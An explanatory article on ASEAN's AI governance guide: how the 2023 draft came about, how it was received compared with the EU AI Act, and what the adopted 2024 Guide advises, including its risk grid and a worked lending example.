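# The 2023 draft ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

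## Why ASEAN decided to write an AI guide

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics contains voluntary recommendations for companies and governments in Southeast Asia on designing and using artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten member states, drafted the guide in 2023 and published it in February 2024. ASEAN sent a confidential draft to technology companies for comment. The news agency Reuters saw the draft and reported in October 2023 that it was business-friendly, in contrast to the AI law that the European Union was negotiating.

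ASEAN first planned a regional AI guide before ChatGPT was released, as a minor item in a five-year plan for digital policy.

### How ASEAN makes decisions

ASEAN's ten members in 2023 were Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Their common rules are in the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). The Charter defines ASEAN as an intergovernmental organisation. Its members undertake to respect one another's sovereignty and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs (Article 2). The basic principle of decision-making is consultation and consensus (Article 20), so in practice a single unwilling government can hold up a common text. If consensus fails, the heads of government may choose how the decision will be made.

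Below the heads of government, ministers meet by field. ASEAN (2020) lists the Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) in an annex to the Charter, updated in December 2019, in place of the telecommunications and information technology ministers listed in the 2007 annex. The ADGMIN meets once a year, and a meeting of senior officials and a council of telecoms regulators work under it. Article 10 of the Charter gives ministerial bodies the tasks of carrying out ASEAN agreements in their field, strengthening cooperation and sending recommendations to the bodies above them, but no power to make laws for companies.

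While the Guide was still in preparation, Kristina Fong, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, pointed out in *ASEAN's New Dilemma* (2023) that ASEAN has no region-wide legislature like the European Parliament. Any common AI policy, she wrote, would therefore consist of non-binding best practices.

ASEAN's lack of a legislature is only part of the reason it wrote a voluntary guide instead of binding rules. Its members do sign binding agreements, on trade and haze pollution for example, and Article 5 of the ASEAN Charter requires them to pass the domestic laws needed to meet their membership obligations. They could legally have signed a treaty on AI, but this was unlikely because their AI policies and digital infrastructure differed so much that they could agree on advice much sooner than on duties. By Fong's count, only six of the ten members had drawn up a national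 AI strategy by mid-2023, and none of the six strategies amounted to binding legislation. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no AI policy at all. Fong also cites World Bank figures showing that in 2020 Singapore had about 128,000 secure internet servers per million people, while Myanmar had 14.

### From the Masterplan to the ministers' statement

The *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025* (ASEAN, 2021) sets out eight "desired outcomes" for ASEAN's digital policy and 37 "enabling actions" to achieve them. The mandate for the Guide is Enabling Action 2.7, which falls under the outcome on the quality and coverage of broadband. It combines guidance on AI governance and ethics with a largely unrelated subject, the regional choice of radio spectrum and technology for the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices). Most of its explanatory text is about an airport that has to choose between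 competing wireless standards.

The plan has only two sentences on AI. It calls for a "trusted ecosystem" in which businesses benefit from innovation and consumers feel confident using AI, and it suggests that a regional guide on governance and ethical issues in deploying AI "could be developed to promote understanding and trust". The planners rated this action as medium importance and published a timetable only for the actions they rated high. Their measures of success for it were the number of countries putting regulatory measures in place, the spread of Internet of Things devices and the revenue from connecting them, none of which would show whether an AI guide had worked.

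The passage is short, but it already sets much of the Guide's character. In it, the planners ask for guidance on *deploying* AI and treat trust as a condition for wider use of the technology. Elsewhere, the Masterplan urges governments to remove unneeded regulatory barriers. The planners did not have general-purpose chatbots in mind when they predicted, in a table of technology trends, that AI would be "very powerful in specific problem areas".

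Work on AI governance had started before the ministers publicly endorsed it. Inquirer's *3rd ADGMIN presses for Asean inclusive, human-centric, sustainable digital future* lists AI governance and ethics among the projects of the digital ministers' 2022 work cycle. The ministers then held their third meeting on the Philippine island of Boracay on 9 and 10 February 2023. Their joint statement is on the website of Singapore's digital ministry as MDDI's *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (2023). In it, the ministers said AI and blockchain needed policies and regulations "to spur the development of these emerging technologies" in a responsible and secure way. They noted that a study of the region's AI landscape was complete, and they welcomed the work on the Guide planned for that year.

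Reuters went slightly further in June 2023, writing that the ministers had agreed in February on the need for a guide, and analysts repeated this. They may have agreed on it at the meeting, but in their published joint statement they welcomed a project that was already under way. The more formal text adopted at the same meeting, ASEAN's *Boracay Digital Declaration* (2023), does not mention AI. The joint statement does not mention generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or audio in response to prompts, although ChatGPT had come out less than three months before. The decision to write a guide was therefore not a response to the chatbot boom, even if the boom is why outsiders became interested in it.

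### Singapore's role and the drafters' sources

Singapore led the drafting, but the Philippines chaired the Digital Ministers' Meeting in 2023. Ivan John Uy, the Philippine secretary for information and communications technology, presided at Boracay, with Singapore's Janil Puthucheary as vice-chair. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired the next meeting in February 2024, with a Thai vice-chair, according to the joint media statement (ASEAN, 2024). Singapore therefore did most of this work as the incoming chair of one ministerial meeting.

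Reuters made the drafting public on 16 June 2023, in a story that ran in The Star as *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code*. Five officials with direct knowledge confirmed that governments were writing the Guide, and three sources said Singapore was leading the talks. All of them spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to talk to the media. They would not describe the contents, citing early discussions and a confidential ASEAN process, but said the Guide would try to balance the economic benefits of AI against its risks. Reuters also reported that the region's policymakers were particularly concerned about disinformation on an industrial scale. A spokesman for Singapore's communications ministry described the country's role more softly than the anonymous sources had, saying that as 2024 chair it would be "collaborating" with the other members to develop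 a practical guide.

Singapore has since claimed more credit for the Guide. Its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states on its web page *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* that it led the Guide's development and consulted the member states, ASEAN's dialogue partners (outside powers with formal ties to ASEAN, such as the United States, China and the EU) and "key industry partners". The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, lists Singapore's communications ministry as the organisation responsible for the Guide in its register of AI policies. The other ASEAN members still had to endorse the finished text, so Singapore did not have the final say.

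The drafters did not start from a blank page. In the introduction to the adopted Guide, ASEAN names two texts that they consulted:

- UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, of 23 November 2021. This is a non-binding statement of values, principles and policy advice that the member states of the UN's cultural and scientific agency adopted.
- The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, of 8 April 2019. An expert group wrote these for the European Commission, and companies may follow them or not.

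The introduction also cites two examples of what governments and international bodies had already issued. One is an OECD recommendation of May 2019 that sets out principles for AI. The other is Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition dates from January 2020 and offers companies voluntary, practical guidance. The introduction mentions the Model Framework only in passing, but the adopted Guide has the same four headings: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

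None of these texts is a law. The European influence on the Guide came from the EU's voluntary 2019 guidelines, published two years before the Commission proposed binding rules.

### The EU AI Act and its reception in Asia

Those binding rules were the obvious comparison in 2023. The Commission had proposed an AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Parliament lengthened the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses and added provisions on generative AI and on foundation models, the large general models on which many applications run. The Act was still a bill that summer, and its list of bans could still change in the Parliament's upcoming talks with the Commission and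 the Council, where the member governments sit.

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches heavier duties to the riskier ones. DailyAI's *EU AI Act passes crucial vote and enters final stages of negotiations* (2023) gives the four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Uses in the top tier would be illegal, and SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) mentions social scoring, the grading of people by their behaviour or characteristics, as one of them. The Parliament also wanted to ban AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, according to its press release, reprinted in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. High-risk uses, in areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and elections, would stay legal under strict conditions.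 Providers of generative systems would have to disclose that content came from AI, and companies that broke the rules would face fines.

The EU hoped that other countries would copy its AI rules. Reuters reported in July 2023 that the EU and its member states had sent officials for talks with at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines (*EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, BusinessWorld). The model was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that has shaped rules far outside Europe. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Reuters that the aim was to have the EU's rules "copied, applicable and mirrored" elsewhere.

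Seven people close to the discussions called the response lukewarm. Many governments preferred to wait and see, or leaned towards something more flexible. An official from Singapore said the country wanted to see how the technology evolved before adapting its regulations. Officials from both Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty rules might stifle innovation. Japan was leaning towards softer rules, and a South Korean official expressed more interest in what the G7 was doing. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, remained confident that Europe and partners such as Japan would end up "not too far from each other".

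Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and it names only two ASEAN governments. Those two mattered most for the Guide, as the Philippines chaired the Digital Ministers' Meeting in 2023 and Singapore was about to take over. The Masterplan had already asked for guidance in 2021, so the Guide's voluntary form should not be read as ASEAN's answer to the European visitors. The lobbying turned a routine choice of instrument into a visible disagreement, because Brussels was offering a law to copy while Southeast Asia was already writing voluntary guidance.

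### What analysts asked of the Guide

Researchers who followed the drafting in the summer of 2023 mostly accepted that the Guide would be voluntary, but they disagreed about what a voluntary text could achieve.

Fong, writing in August, wanted the Guide to help members with weaker laws catch up. AI rules depend on laws about data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and consumer protection, which several members had not finished. Brunei and Myanmar, for example, still lacked data privacy legislation, and Cambodia and Myanmar lacked cybersecurity legislation. Fong suggested that the Guide could include a timeline for reaching a common minimum. This was the most demanding of the proposals, because the Guide would have no legal force. Fong also suggested that Singapore could steer the Guide towards international standards, including good regulatory principles in the EU's AI Act,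 which might affect Southeast Asian companies doing business with European ones whatever ASEAN decided. Fong hoped for a strategy that was "not just symbolic in form".

Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, compared the European, American and Chinese approaches to AI governance in the school's *How ASEAN can Contribute to International AI Governance Frameworks* (2023). The paper advised ASEAN to borrow from each to handle risk, recognise rights and oversee the trustworthiness of content without stifling innovation. It also recommended that ASEAN join any UN body set up to oversee AI, and that its governments share more information, perhaps starting from AI Verify, a Singaporean toolkit for testing AI models against governance principles. Trajano wanted each country to study expert and public opinion at home too, because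 AI would operate in different circumstances in each country.

Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US-based think tank, had doubts about borrowing frameworks from elsewhere. ASEAN governments see AI through a "pragmatic, utilitarian lens", as a way to boost the economy and improve public services, Noor told Sarmiento (2023) in *AI rules needed in ASEAN, experts say*. In the longer version of the interview in China Daily, Noor added that the region tends to adapt frameworks and terms from the global north with too little attention to its own history, society and culture. A common set of guidelines could give the region more say over its digital future and help redress structural inequities. The complaint is partly right about the Guide, which draws on OECD principles and EU guidelines, the kind of text Noor had in mind. But the Guide also draws on UNESCO, whose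 membership is global, and bases its structure on a framework from within the region.

Shashi Jayakumar, also writing for RSIS, had the lowest expectations in September, when few details of the Guide were available. In *Ethics and Philosophy and Technology Are Colliding Right Now*, Jayakumar (2023) treated ASEAN's slow progress on cybersecurity as the best indication of how its work on AI would go. He expected members to take a long time to reach a shared understanding of the risks, and thought the Guide would almost certainly contain only what they could all accept for now, "a low-hanging fruit". He also expected Singapore to be a key player, and advised it not to let the region's hesitancy hold it back.

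## The draft shown to technology companies in 2023

The first details of the Guide came out about a month after Jayakumar wrote, in a Reuters story of 11 October 2023, *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*. Nearly everything known about the draft still comes from that story, and no copy appears to be public. The reporters, Fanny Potkin and Supantha Mukherjee, had read the confidential text. Three sources told them that ASEAN was circulating it to technology companies for feedback, and that the digital ministers would probably finalise it at their meeting at the end of January 2024. Unnamed senior officials in three ASEAN countries also gave their views.

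The story is good evidence of what the draft contained, because the reporters had seen it. But they paraphrased it, quoting almost nothing beyond the title, so its exact wording and anything they left out are unknown. They also referred to the "current version", so there may have been others. Their account of how the draft circulated relies on anonymous sources, although one recipient, IBM, commented on the text on the record.

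### What Reuters reported of the text

According to Reuters, the draft was voluntary, and ASEAN meant it to guide its members' domestic regulation. It differed from the EU AI Act mainly in having no category of unacceptable risk, the tier in which the EU planned to make uses of AI illegal. A company that followed the draft would have assessed how risky its system was, but no risk rating would have meant that ASEAN considered the use unacceptable. National law could still forbid the use. In the adopted Guide, ASEAN tells companies to obey each country's laws and adds that the Guide does not replace them. The draft probably had a similar clause, though Reuters does not mention one.

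The draft ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics advised companies to set up a structure for assessing AI risks and to train staff in AI governance. It left the specifics to companies and local regulators, so two companies could both have followed the advice while testing their systems for quite different things.

The draft also asked companies to take countries' cultural differences into account. This could mean that a system built mostly on English text should not mishandle the region's languages and customs, which would improve the service for everyone, including people who criticise a government online. It could also mean that companies should respect each government's limits on speech, which would make the service more restricted for those critics. Reuters leaned towards the second meaning, citing the region's divergent rules on censorship, misinformation and hate speech and Thailand's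 laws against criticising the monarchy. Grace Yuehan Wang, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, was closer to the first in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, stressing cultural and linguistic diversity and pointing to PhoGPT, a model trained for Vietnamese, as a sign that English-dominant systems do not suit every society. In the introduction to the adopted Guide, ASEAN wants AI decisions "aligned with national and corporate values" as well as with wider social norms, which leaves both meanings possible.

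The drafters warned of misinformation, impersonation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), but left each country to work out its own response. DW's *AI regulations* (2024) gives a likely reason. ASEAN's members include liberal democracies and one-party communist states with different censorship laws, and analysts told the broadcaster that this made it hard to agree on how to manage harmful AI-generated content. The warning suggests that the October draft already dealt with generative AI in some form, although the ministers had not mentioned it in February. In the summary of the adopted Guide, ASEAN lists disinformation, deepfakes and impersonation among the risks of generative AI, so the passage the reporters read may have been an early version of that list.

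Reuters also reported that the draft urged governments to help companies by funding research and development. It provided for a working group on AI implementation under the digital ministers, and for periodic review of the text. The adopted Guide assigns this review to ASEAN's sectoral bodies, "in consultation with industry partners". It is unknown whether the October draft already gave companies that role.

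### Who saw the draft and what they said about it

Reuters named Meta, IBM and Google as recipients, and its wording implies there were others. Meta and Google did not respond to the agency's request for comment. Stephen Braim, IBM's vice president of government affairs in Asia, said he was pleased that the guide "aligns closely with other leading AI frameworks", and gave the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as an example. That framework, from the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives organisations voluntary guidelines for identifying and managing the risks of their AI systems.

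Braim's remark suggests that multinationals want guidance similar to what they already follow. A company that follows NIST could then use much the same procedures in Southeast Asia. The remark is not evidence that the drafters copied NIST, which ASEAN does not name in the introduction to the adopted Guide. According to Newsbytes.PH's *IBM calls on Asean markets to push responsible GenAI use*, IBM told a roundtable on 19 March, apparently in 2024, that governments should regulate high-risk uses of AI more strictly and hold those who create and deploy AI liable. It opposed licensing. At the same event, Braim praised the "light touch, risk-based approach" of the ASEAN countries that were writing AI rules.

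Google and IBM, two of the three known recipients, already worked closely with the government of Singapore, which led the drafting. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *AI Governance in Southeast Asia* (2023), a survey by a lobby group for more than 165 companies, describes two of the ways they did so. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba sat on Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which advises the government on commercial uses of AI. IBM and Google were also among the first members of the AI Verify Foundation, alongside IMDA, Singapore's regulator.

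All the known recipients were American. Wang found no public information that any Chinese company had received the draft, even though China is ASEAN's largest trading partner, and suggests that concerns about data security and privacy may have been the reason. That is possible, but the list of recipients was incomplete and Alibaba had its own route to Singapore's officials through its seat, so the absence of a Chinese name is weak evidence that Chinese companies were left out.

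Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, lists member states and dialogue partners as well as industry among those consulted, but does not mention civil society. As a dialogue partner, the EU may have had a chance to comment, though Fong does not say which partners replied.

No company, trade association or civil society group appears to have published written comments on the draft. In an October survey published while the draft was circulating, the US-ASEAN Business Council wrote that the Guide could become "an important guiding force" and that the Council would keep monitoring AI policy in the region, but it did not discuss the draft's text.

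Singapore was more open about its own guidance that summer. Its privacy regulator held a public consultation on using personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, and published the responses on its website. These include letters dated 30 August 2023 from the US-ASEAN Business Council (2023) and the software industry association BSA (2023).

Later ASEAN texts on digital policy have drawn complaints about closed drafting. The Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement* (2025) reports that digital rights, labour and consumer groups objected to having no access to drafts of a regional digital treaty. In *GNI Recommendations for the Proposed ASEAN Guidelines*, the Global Network Initiative asked ASEAN to publish the full draft of its guidelines on digital platforms. Neither complaint concerns the AI guide, but they make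 it more likely that such groups had no copy of the draft guide either.

Without the comments, outsiders cannot tell whether companies asked for lighter duties, clearer definitions or nothing, or whether ASEAN rejected any requests. Companies may also have influenced the text before October. The voluntary form is the only feature that clearly did not come from their feedback on this draft, since Fong already expected it in August.

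### How far the rules were "hands-off"

Technology executives told Reuters that the approach was friendlier to business because it allowed more innovation and limited the compliance burden in a region where local laws were already complex. The point about complex laws is weaker than it sounds, because a voluntary guide adds no duties but leaves ten different sets of national law in place. A company that struggles with the differences between them might gain more from common binding rules, provided those rules were mild. The US-ASEAN Business Council, a lobby group, welcomed the adopted text in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) as "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based" and hoped it would make ASEAN members' policies more alike, but conceded that the effect would depend on how closely governments referred to the Guide.

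The officials were optimistic about what AI could do for Southeast Asia, and thought the EU had pushed for regulation before anyone fully understood the harms and benefits. "We see it as putting 'guardrails' for safer AI," one told Reuters, adding, "We still want innovation." Waiting to regulate makes sense if someone collects evidence in the meantime. The Reuters story mentions no provision for recording harms from AI, though the periodic review comes closest.

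A third argument, about capacity, seems stronger. Kan Min Yen, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told DW that strict regulation could be too taxing for ASEAN governments to implement and oversee, and also hard on startups and multinationals. Laws protect few people if governments cannot enforce them, and several members had not yet finished their basic data protection or cybersecurity laws. Simon Chesterman, also at the university, added that smaller countries fear over-regulation might "constrain innovation or drive it elsewhere".

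Kan also objected to calling the region's rules "loose", and preferred "less specific". That term fits the draft's reported content better than "hands-off", which is a fair description only of the enforcement. The drafters asked companies to do real work, even if nobody would check it. Fong points out that a company following the adopted Guide would need technical, risk management and compliance teams, which cost the smallest firms the most per employee. The risk assessment and training in the draft would also have cost money. Google or IBM could easily have afforded them, and a small company could have ignored the advice. "Business-friendly" is less contentious than "hands-off", since ASEAN (2024) used the term for the adopted Guide in its own business bulletin in July 2024.

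### Whether the draft was a setback for the EU

Reuters called the ASEAN approach a setback to the EU's push for globally harmonised rules. It was a setback to the hope van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, had voiced in July that the EU's rules would be copied elsewhere. By October, European officials took a milder line. A European Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the EU was "not seeking full harmonisation", because it was mindful of cultural differences, and that what mattered was having similar principles. Van Huffelen now spoke of coming together on "the basic principles of human rights", and thought the two sides were close enough to bridge their differences.

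European officials may have settled for a more modest goal after the lukewarm reception in Asia, or a minister from one member state may have spoken more freely in July than the Commission would have. Either way, agreeing on similar principles would have been easy, because the drafters had consulted the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the two sides already shared much of the vocabulary. An agreement on principles alone would have left out enforcement, on which they disagreed. The EU had put enforcement and risk controls at the centre of its bill out of concern for civil rights and security.

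The usual comparison with the EU's success in data protection makes it look premature to call the draft a setback for the EU. DW reported that many in the EU had hoped ASEAN would lean towards the AI Act, because Southeast Asian countries had copied much of the EU's privacy law. But they had done so in national legislation, and a voluntary regional text could not show whether the same governments would later borrow from the AI Act at home. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told DW that ASEAN members had not ruled out comprehensive AI laws like the EU's and would watch closely how the Act worked. The EU's risk-based approach has influenced national policies in the region, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*. In 2023 the EU did not get a regional endorsement of its law, which ASEAN had never been likely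 to give.

### What ASEAN could have done instead

The draft had no fines or inspectors because ASEAN cannot make laws for companies. It also had no list of unacceptable uses, although ASEAN could have included one in a voluntary guide. UNESCO cannot make laws for companies either, yet its 2021 Recommendation, one of the texts that ASEAN's drafters consulted, advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The need for consensus is a more likely reason for the missing list than the lack of legal power, because any one government could have objected to a list that touched its own policing or censorship. This is a guess, since nothing public shows whether the drafters considered such a list.

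ASEAN could also have set a timetable for members to reach a common legal minimum, as Fong had proposed in August, or published the draft for public comment, as Singapore did with its own guidance. Or it could have treated the Guide as a first step towards binding rules. Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, wanted something like this. He said in January 2024 that the Philippines would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. Wang links the plan to the country's outsourcing industry, where generative AI threatened an estimated 1.6 million jobs.

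A treaty was the most demanding option, but ASEAN has since signed one that covers AI. Talks on a Digital Economy Framework Agreement began in September 2023, a month before the news of the draft guide, and members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026 (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It is ASEAN's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and it enters into force 180 days after signing. The negotiations took more than three years, so a treaty could not have been ready for the ministers' meeting in early 2024. Even this binding agreement lets countries that are ready start particular projects while others join later, because digital infrastructure and regulation still differ widely across the region.

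## What the adopted Guide tells companies and governments to do

The digital ministers endorsed the Guide at their meeting in Singapore, which ended on 2 February 2024. The published text is more than 80 pages long. Most of it is advice to organisations that build or use AI, followed by two short chapters for policymakers, a questionnaire for assessing risk and a set of case studies.

### Scope and principles

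The Guide covers only traditional AI, meaning systems that mainly recommend, filter or predict, such as a bank's fraud detector or an online shop's product suggestions. It also covers only "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and the Guide could include or exclude it, depending on whether "non" applies only to "military" or also to "dual-use". A company whose drone software finds diseased crops, but could also find vehicles, cannot tell whether the advice is meant for it. The phrase appears in both the summary and the objectives, and the list of definitions has no entry for "dual-use".

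Most of the advice is for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than developers, who design or produce one. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and it may know little about how the system works. ASEAN therefore suggests that deployers write contracts requiring developers to tell them about the training data, the model and its safeguards. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small shop renting software from a multinational probably has to accept the standard contract.

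The Guide has seven principles:

- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when a company is using AI on them and be able to understand its decisions.
- **Fairness and equity:** companies should test their systems for bias and correct any they find, so that AI does not deepen existing discrimination.
- **Security and safety:** companies should assess and reduce known risks, and protect their systems against attack.
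- **Human-centricity:** AI should benefit people and should not manipulate them through deceptive design.
- **Privacy and data governance:** companies should obey data protection law and collect no more personal data than they need.
- **Accountability and integrity:** deployers should answer for what their systems decide and correct mistakes.
- **Robustness and reliability:** systems should give consistent results and cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

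The Guide allows wide exceptions to transparency. If a model is a "black box" that is difficult or impossible to explain, the company may explain the effects of its decisions instead. It may keep a fraud detector's workings secret, which makes sense because criminals would use the information. It may also protect algorithms that are important to its business. That exception is harder to limit, since almost any company can call its model commercially sensitive.

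### The four areas of company practice

The first area is internal governance. Companies should decide who is responsible for each AI system, train those people and send riskier projects to more senior staff for approval. They can also set up an ethics board with members from law, technology and other fields. One case study describes how Singapore's government handles approval for its own products. A team needs no permission to experiment internally, but a central AI group must approve the product before outsiders test it and again before full release. These products use large language models, which are generative AI and so fall outside the Guide's stated scope.

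The second area, the level of human involvement in decisions, contains the risk method described below.

Operations management is the longest of the four. It follows an AI system through five stages: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, building the model, checking the results, and running and monitoring the system. The Guide lists questions for companies to ask at each stage, which the law firm Linklaters highlights when comparing the Guide with Singapore's Model Framework (*Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*). The Guide advises companies, for instance, to avoid letting gender or ethnicity drive a decision, but to use the same data to check whether the results are biased. It also advises them to look for other data that could stand in for ethnicity, such as a home address.

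The fourth area is communication. Companies should tell customers when they are using AI, give them a way to complain, and help employees whose jobs AI changes.

Several of the case studies come from companies and are weak evidence that the advice works. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up, predicts hospital bills for patients at four hospitals with "82% accuracy", but the case study does not explain what counts as an accurate prediction. It also credits "objective and consistent machine predictions" with sparing patients from human bias, although ASEAN warns in the chapter on data that AI systems can pick up human bias from their training data.

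### How the risk method works

The method has four steps:

1. The company asks how severe the harm from its system could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it is.
2. It places the system on a two-by-two grid, with severity of harm on one axis and probability on the other. Each can be low or high.
3. It grades the system as minimal, medium or high risk.
4. It chooses how much control people will have over the system's decisions.

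The Guide describes three levels of human control. With a **human-in-the-loop**, the system only makes recommendations and a person makes every decision, as when a doctor considers a diagnosis suggested by AI. With a **human-over-the-loop**, the system acts while a person supervises and can step in, as when a driver keeps their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. With a **human-out-of-the-loop**, the system acts alone and nobody can override it. The Guide's example is an algorithm that recommends products to shoppers.

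ASEAN warns that a person kept in the loop to check an AI system's recommendations can develop "automation bias". After approving many correct recommendations, the person gets used to clicking "approve" and misses the occasional error.

The wording of the third step is flawed because, taken literally, it leaves no room for medium risk. A system is minimal risk if it has "low severity and probability of harm", and high risk if it has "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm". The "or" makes three of the grid's four cells high risk, and the fourth is minimal risk. The definition of medium risk does not help, because it refers only to the nature of the system and its industry, and the printed grid labels its cells by severity and probability but not by grade. The table shows how the grades depend on the "or".

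| Severity | Probability | Grade if high risk needs both | Grade if high risk needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Minimal | Minimal |
| Low | High | Medium, by elimination | High |
| High | Low | Medium, by elimination | High |
| High | High | High | High |

ASEAN probably meant that the severity and probability of harm both had to be high. Just below the grades, the Guide recommends a human-in-the-loop for systems with "high severity and probability of harm", and The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* (2024) repeats that version in its summary.

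Requiring both low probability and low severity of harm for a low-risk grade still leaves a contradiction. The grid comes from Singapore's Model Framework, where the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) used it without the three grades. The PDPC gives the example of an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the shop needs no human in the loop, however often the system is wrong. Under ASEAN's grades, a shop whose system was often wrong would be at least medium risk, and so would need full or supervisory human control. But ASEAN uses product recommendations as its example of a system that can run alone.

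The Guide also has no numerical thresholds. ASEAN leaves companies to define harm and calculate its severity and probability, because these vary by sector. This is reasonable, because a 2% error rate would matter little in film recommendations but a great deal in cancer screening. But ASEAN could have listed the uses it considered high risk without setting any numbers. Tomofuji (2026), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, notes that the Guide, unlike the EU AI Act, has no such list. Companies must also ask how many people a system could affect, but the grid has no axis for that number.

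### An invented example: a lender

Suppose a lender uses AI to approve or refuse consumer loans. Each year 50,000 people apply, and it refuses 10,000 of them. The system wrongly refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid, or 2% of all applicants. These figures are invented, and a real lender could only estimate how many refusals were wrong, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

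Two firms with identical systems and customers now fill in Annex A, the Guide's risk questionnaire. In question 3.1, they estimate the probability and severity of harm. The first firm rates severity as low because most people it refuses can apply to another lender. It counts probability per applicant, gets 2%, and rates that as low too, so it classifies its system as minimal risk.

Some of the second firm's applicants are traders who need the money to buy stock. ASEAN includes effects on livelihoods among the factors to consider, so the firm rates severity as high. It also notices that one refusal in ten is wrong and that the system will almost certainly harm people, at a rate of nearly three a day, so it rates probability as high too. That makes the system high risk. Both firms have been careful, and nothing in the Guide shows that either is wrong. If a third firm rated severity as high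 and probability as low, its grade would depend on how it understood "and/or".

Question 3.2 is about how much human involvement is appropriate. The first firm lets the system decide alone. The second has a loan officer decide every application, which takes about 8,300 hours a year at ten minutes each, or the work of four or five full-time employees. Checking only the refusals would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one employee's work. The Guide gives firms little help in choosing between these options, because ASEAN shortened the Singaporean questionnaire it adapted. PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* suggests, for example, that staff review a result when the system's statistical confidence falls below a set level, and it lists the cost of manual review as one factor to weigh. The answer to 3.2 in Annex A contains only the names of the three approaches and a reminder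 to consider severity, probability and "other relevant factors".

Question 3.3 covers how the firm will find and reduce risks once the system is running. The Guide suggests performance targets, alerts when performance drops and plans for when safeguards fail. Both firms should also check who the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants are. Suppose 5,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 400 of them are wrongly refused. Their error rate is 8%, against 1.3% for everyone else, a difference the 2% average doesn't show. ASEAN encourages companies to give special consideration to marginalised groups, so the first firm would have good reason to revise its grade.

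Question 3.4 asks how staff could take control of a safety-critical system, or how it could shut down safely. Both lenders could reasonably answer that this does not apply to them. They would still benefit from one of the suggestions beside the question, which is to have the system pass cases to a person when it is very unsure of the answer.

The rest of the Guide covers what firms should tell applicants. Under the Guide, both firms should consider disclosing that they use AI, and should give more detail because the decisions affect people directly. The Guide includes a sample explanation that suits a lender: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

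Applicants have no firm right to opt out. Companies can consider offering a choice where it is "feasible and practical", taking into account the risk to individuals and the inefficiency of running two systems. The second firm could easily offer a choice because it already employs loan officers. The first could decide that doing so would cost too much, but it should then collect feedback from applicants instead.

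Human review also depends on the firm's judgement. ASEAN considers it "reasonable" to offer a review when a fully automated decision may have a significant impact on someone. The first firm has already rated the harm as low, so it could decide not to offer one. A trader it refused might never reach a person, whereas the second firm would have had a loan officer look at the application from the start. Even if the first firm did offer reviews, they would help only those who asked, and many people would not know that their refusal was a mistake.

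### Advice to governments and to ASEAN

The chapter for national governments has five recommendations:

- **Skills:** retrain workers whose jobs AI changes, and design courses together with companies.
- **Start-ups:** offer grants, open up selected government data and make it easier to move data across borders.
- **Research:** fund researchers, scholarships and computing infrastructure, and set up sandboxes where developers can try out systems under official supervision.
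- **Tools:** help businesses adopt software that tests AI for bias or explains its decisions, such as Singapore's AI Verify.
- **Public awareness:** teach people what AI can do, how it can harm them and how to recognise misinformation.

The five recommendations mostly aim to develop an AI industry. None of them is to pass an AI law, appoint a regulator or give people a way to challenge automated decisions. ASEAN does encourage authorities to refer to the Guide when they write their own policies, and asks governments to make their data protection laws and AI governance more consistent with one another. Some of the start-up advice also gives companies a commercial reason to behave well. For example, governments could set up an online marketplace where start-ups show investors how they follow AI governance principles.

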